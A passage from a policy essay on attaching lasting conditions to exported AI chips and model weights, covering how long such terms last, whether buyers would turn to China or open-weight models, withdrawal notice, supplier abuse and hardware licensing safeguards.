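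A model needs a separate rule because it doesn't become less dangerous as the chips age. Lifting the restrictions on the model at the same time as those on the chips would make sense only if freely available models had caught up by then, or if defences had improved so much that its abilities no longer mattered.

Finke examines a similar choice for whole agreements. A fixed date is easy to verify but may have little to do with the danger. A panel of experts can judge the danger, but governments may disagree with it and resent the loss of control. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets conditions for relaxing the limits. For a supplied model, this could mean terms that can't lapse for five years and are then reviewed every two years. The terms should continue unless the panel ends them, because a deadlock would otherwise end them unintentionally.

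### Would buyers go elsewhere?

A buyer that dislikes the terms has few other suppliers to choose from for the most advanced chips. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. The United States and its allies could therefore set common terms that would be hard to avoid.

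China is the main exception. It already makes some notable AI chips, and O'Keefe warned that it might offer technology with fewer conditions. Chinese chipmakers probably have to serve Chinese companies first, since Beijing has been steering those companies away from Nvidia. That limits what the chipmakers can sell abroad for now, but may not for long. Strict terms could end this limit sooner by giving them more foreign customers.

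A supplier can make its offer more attractive. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, advised the United States to keep helping the Gulf states build secure data centres, with safeguards. It also recommended giving other countries access to useful AI applications, so that fewer of them would want large computing facilities of their own.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger problem for conditions on models. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a buyer that refused an American company's terms and used one of them instead would probably fall behind by about seven months or a little more. Few governments would accept inspectors for decades to avoid that delay. Lasting conditions on supplied weights are therefore realistic only for a model with some dangerous or valuable ability that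 no open-weight model has.

Conditions on chips last longer than conditions on models, because even a free model needs chips to run, and many of them to serve a whole country or train a successor. The supplier can't control which free models the recipient downloads, but it can limit what the recipient does with them on the supplied hardware.

### Would strict terms keep states out?

Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out of any AI agreement, since their view of the risks may change quickly. He recommends four months' notice, a third of what MIRI's draft requires, based on the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre. A government that expected to lose all its AI chips on leaving might well refuse to join, or might join but hide some chips in advance.

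Nuclear trade gives some reason to think buyers would accept a lasting supply condition. Countries that import nuclear technology from the United States have routinely accepted lasting safeguards on it, but only two have agreed to the "gold standard" of forgoing enrichment and reprocessing. Buyers seem much less willing to give up what they might build themselves. The model clause doesn't require that, since a state that left the agreement would keep its own chips and any bought from suppliers that set no such terms.

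The clause is a weaker barrier to superintelligence than MIRI's draft because a state with a large chip industry could leave the agreement and carry on with its own hardware. For most countries, which have no such industry, the clause and the draft would have a similar effect on large clusters.

### What if the supplier abuses its position?

Buyers have good reason to worry about this. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* reported on a draft American rule that would have required permission for virtually all AI chip exports. The rule would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centres, and on what conditions. The Commerce Department withdrew it a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official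 said the discussions had been preliminary. Even so, a government planning a ten-year investment would notice that it had nearly needed permission it had never agreed to seek.

A supply clause can't stop the supplier from changing its export law, but it can make the change a breach that carries a penalty. An outside panel would decide whether an event listed in the agreement justified refusing to renew a licence. The chip could accept a renewal signed by either the supplier or the panel, so the supplier couldn't cut off a state by ignoring the panel's decision. The panel would still sign for a state in a tariff dispute, but neither would sign for a state that had blocked inspection.

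Both sides also need to be able to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one group of countries designs the licensing mechanism, that group could build in hidden flaws that let it restrict the other group's chips. They suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each group, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. This would raise the cost somewhat and require a casing around both processors that neither group could open undetected. Engineers know much less about proving a casing secure than about checking software.

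### Can a determined state just ignore the clause?

Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. Their draft agreement therefore reserves the right to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a state that tries to build superintelligence, even after that state has withdrawn. A supply clause would be better without such a threat, because the threat would frighten off buyers and a state that had withdrawn could argue that it no longer consented. The attacker would then have to rely on the general right of self-defence, and many governments would dispute that this right covers bombing a data centre before anyone has attacked.

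The clause is more useful against a government that wants to leave the treaty but not to become isolated. India signed a new inspection agreement for Tarapur, probably because it still needed fuel. A state with ageing chips would similarly want new ones, along with repairs and cloud services. If every major supplier had the same clause, breaching one supplier's clause could justify all of them in refusing to supply the state. The state would then have to weigh what it could do with its present chips against years without replacements.

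If a state decides that one training run is worth the consequences of breaking the agreement, only physical measures can stop it. The supplier can deliver the chips in stages, so that no single breach involves all of them. It can also license a fixed amount of computing at a time and keep the most sensitive work in data centres outside the recipient's territory. These measures make the chips less attractive to buyers, so a supplier would probably use them only for the largest orders and the least predictable customers.
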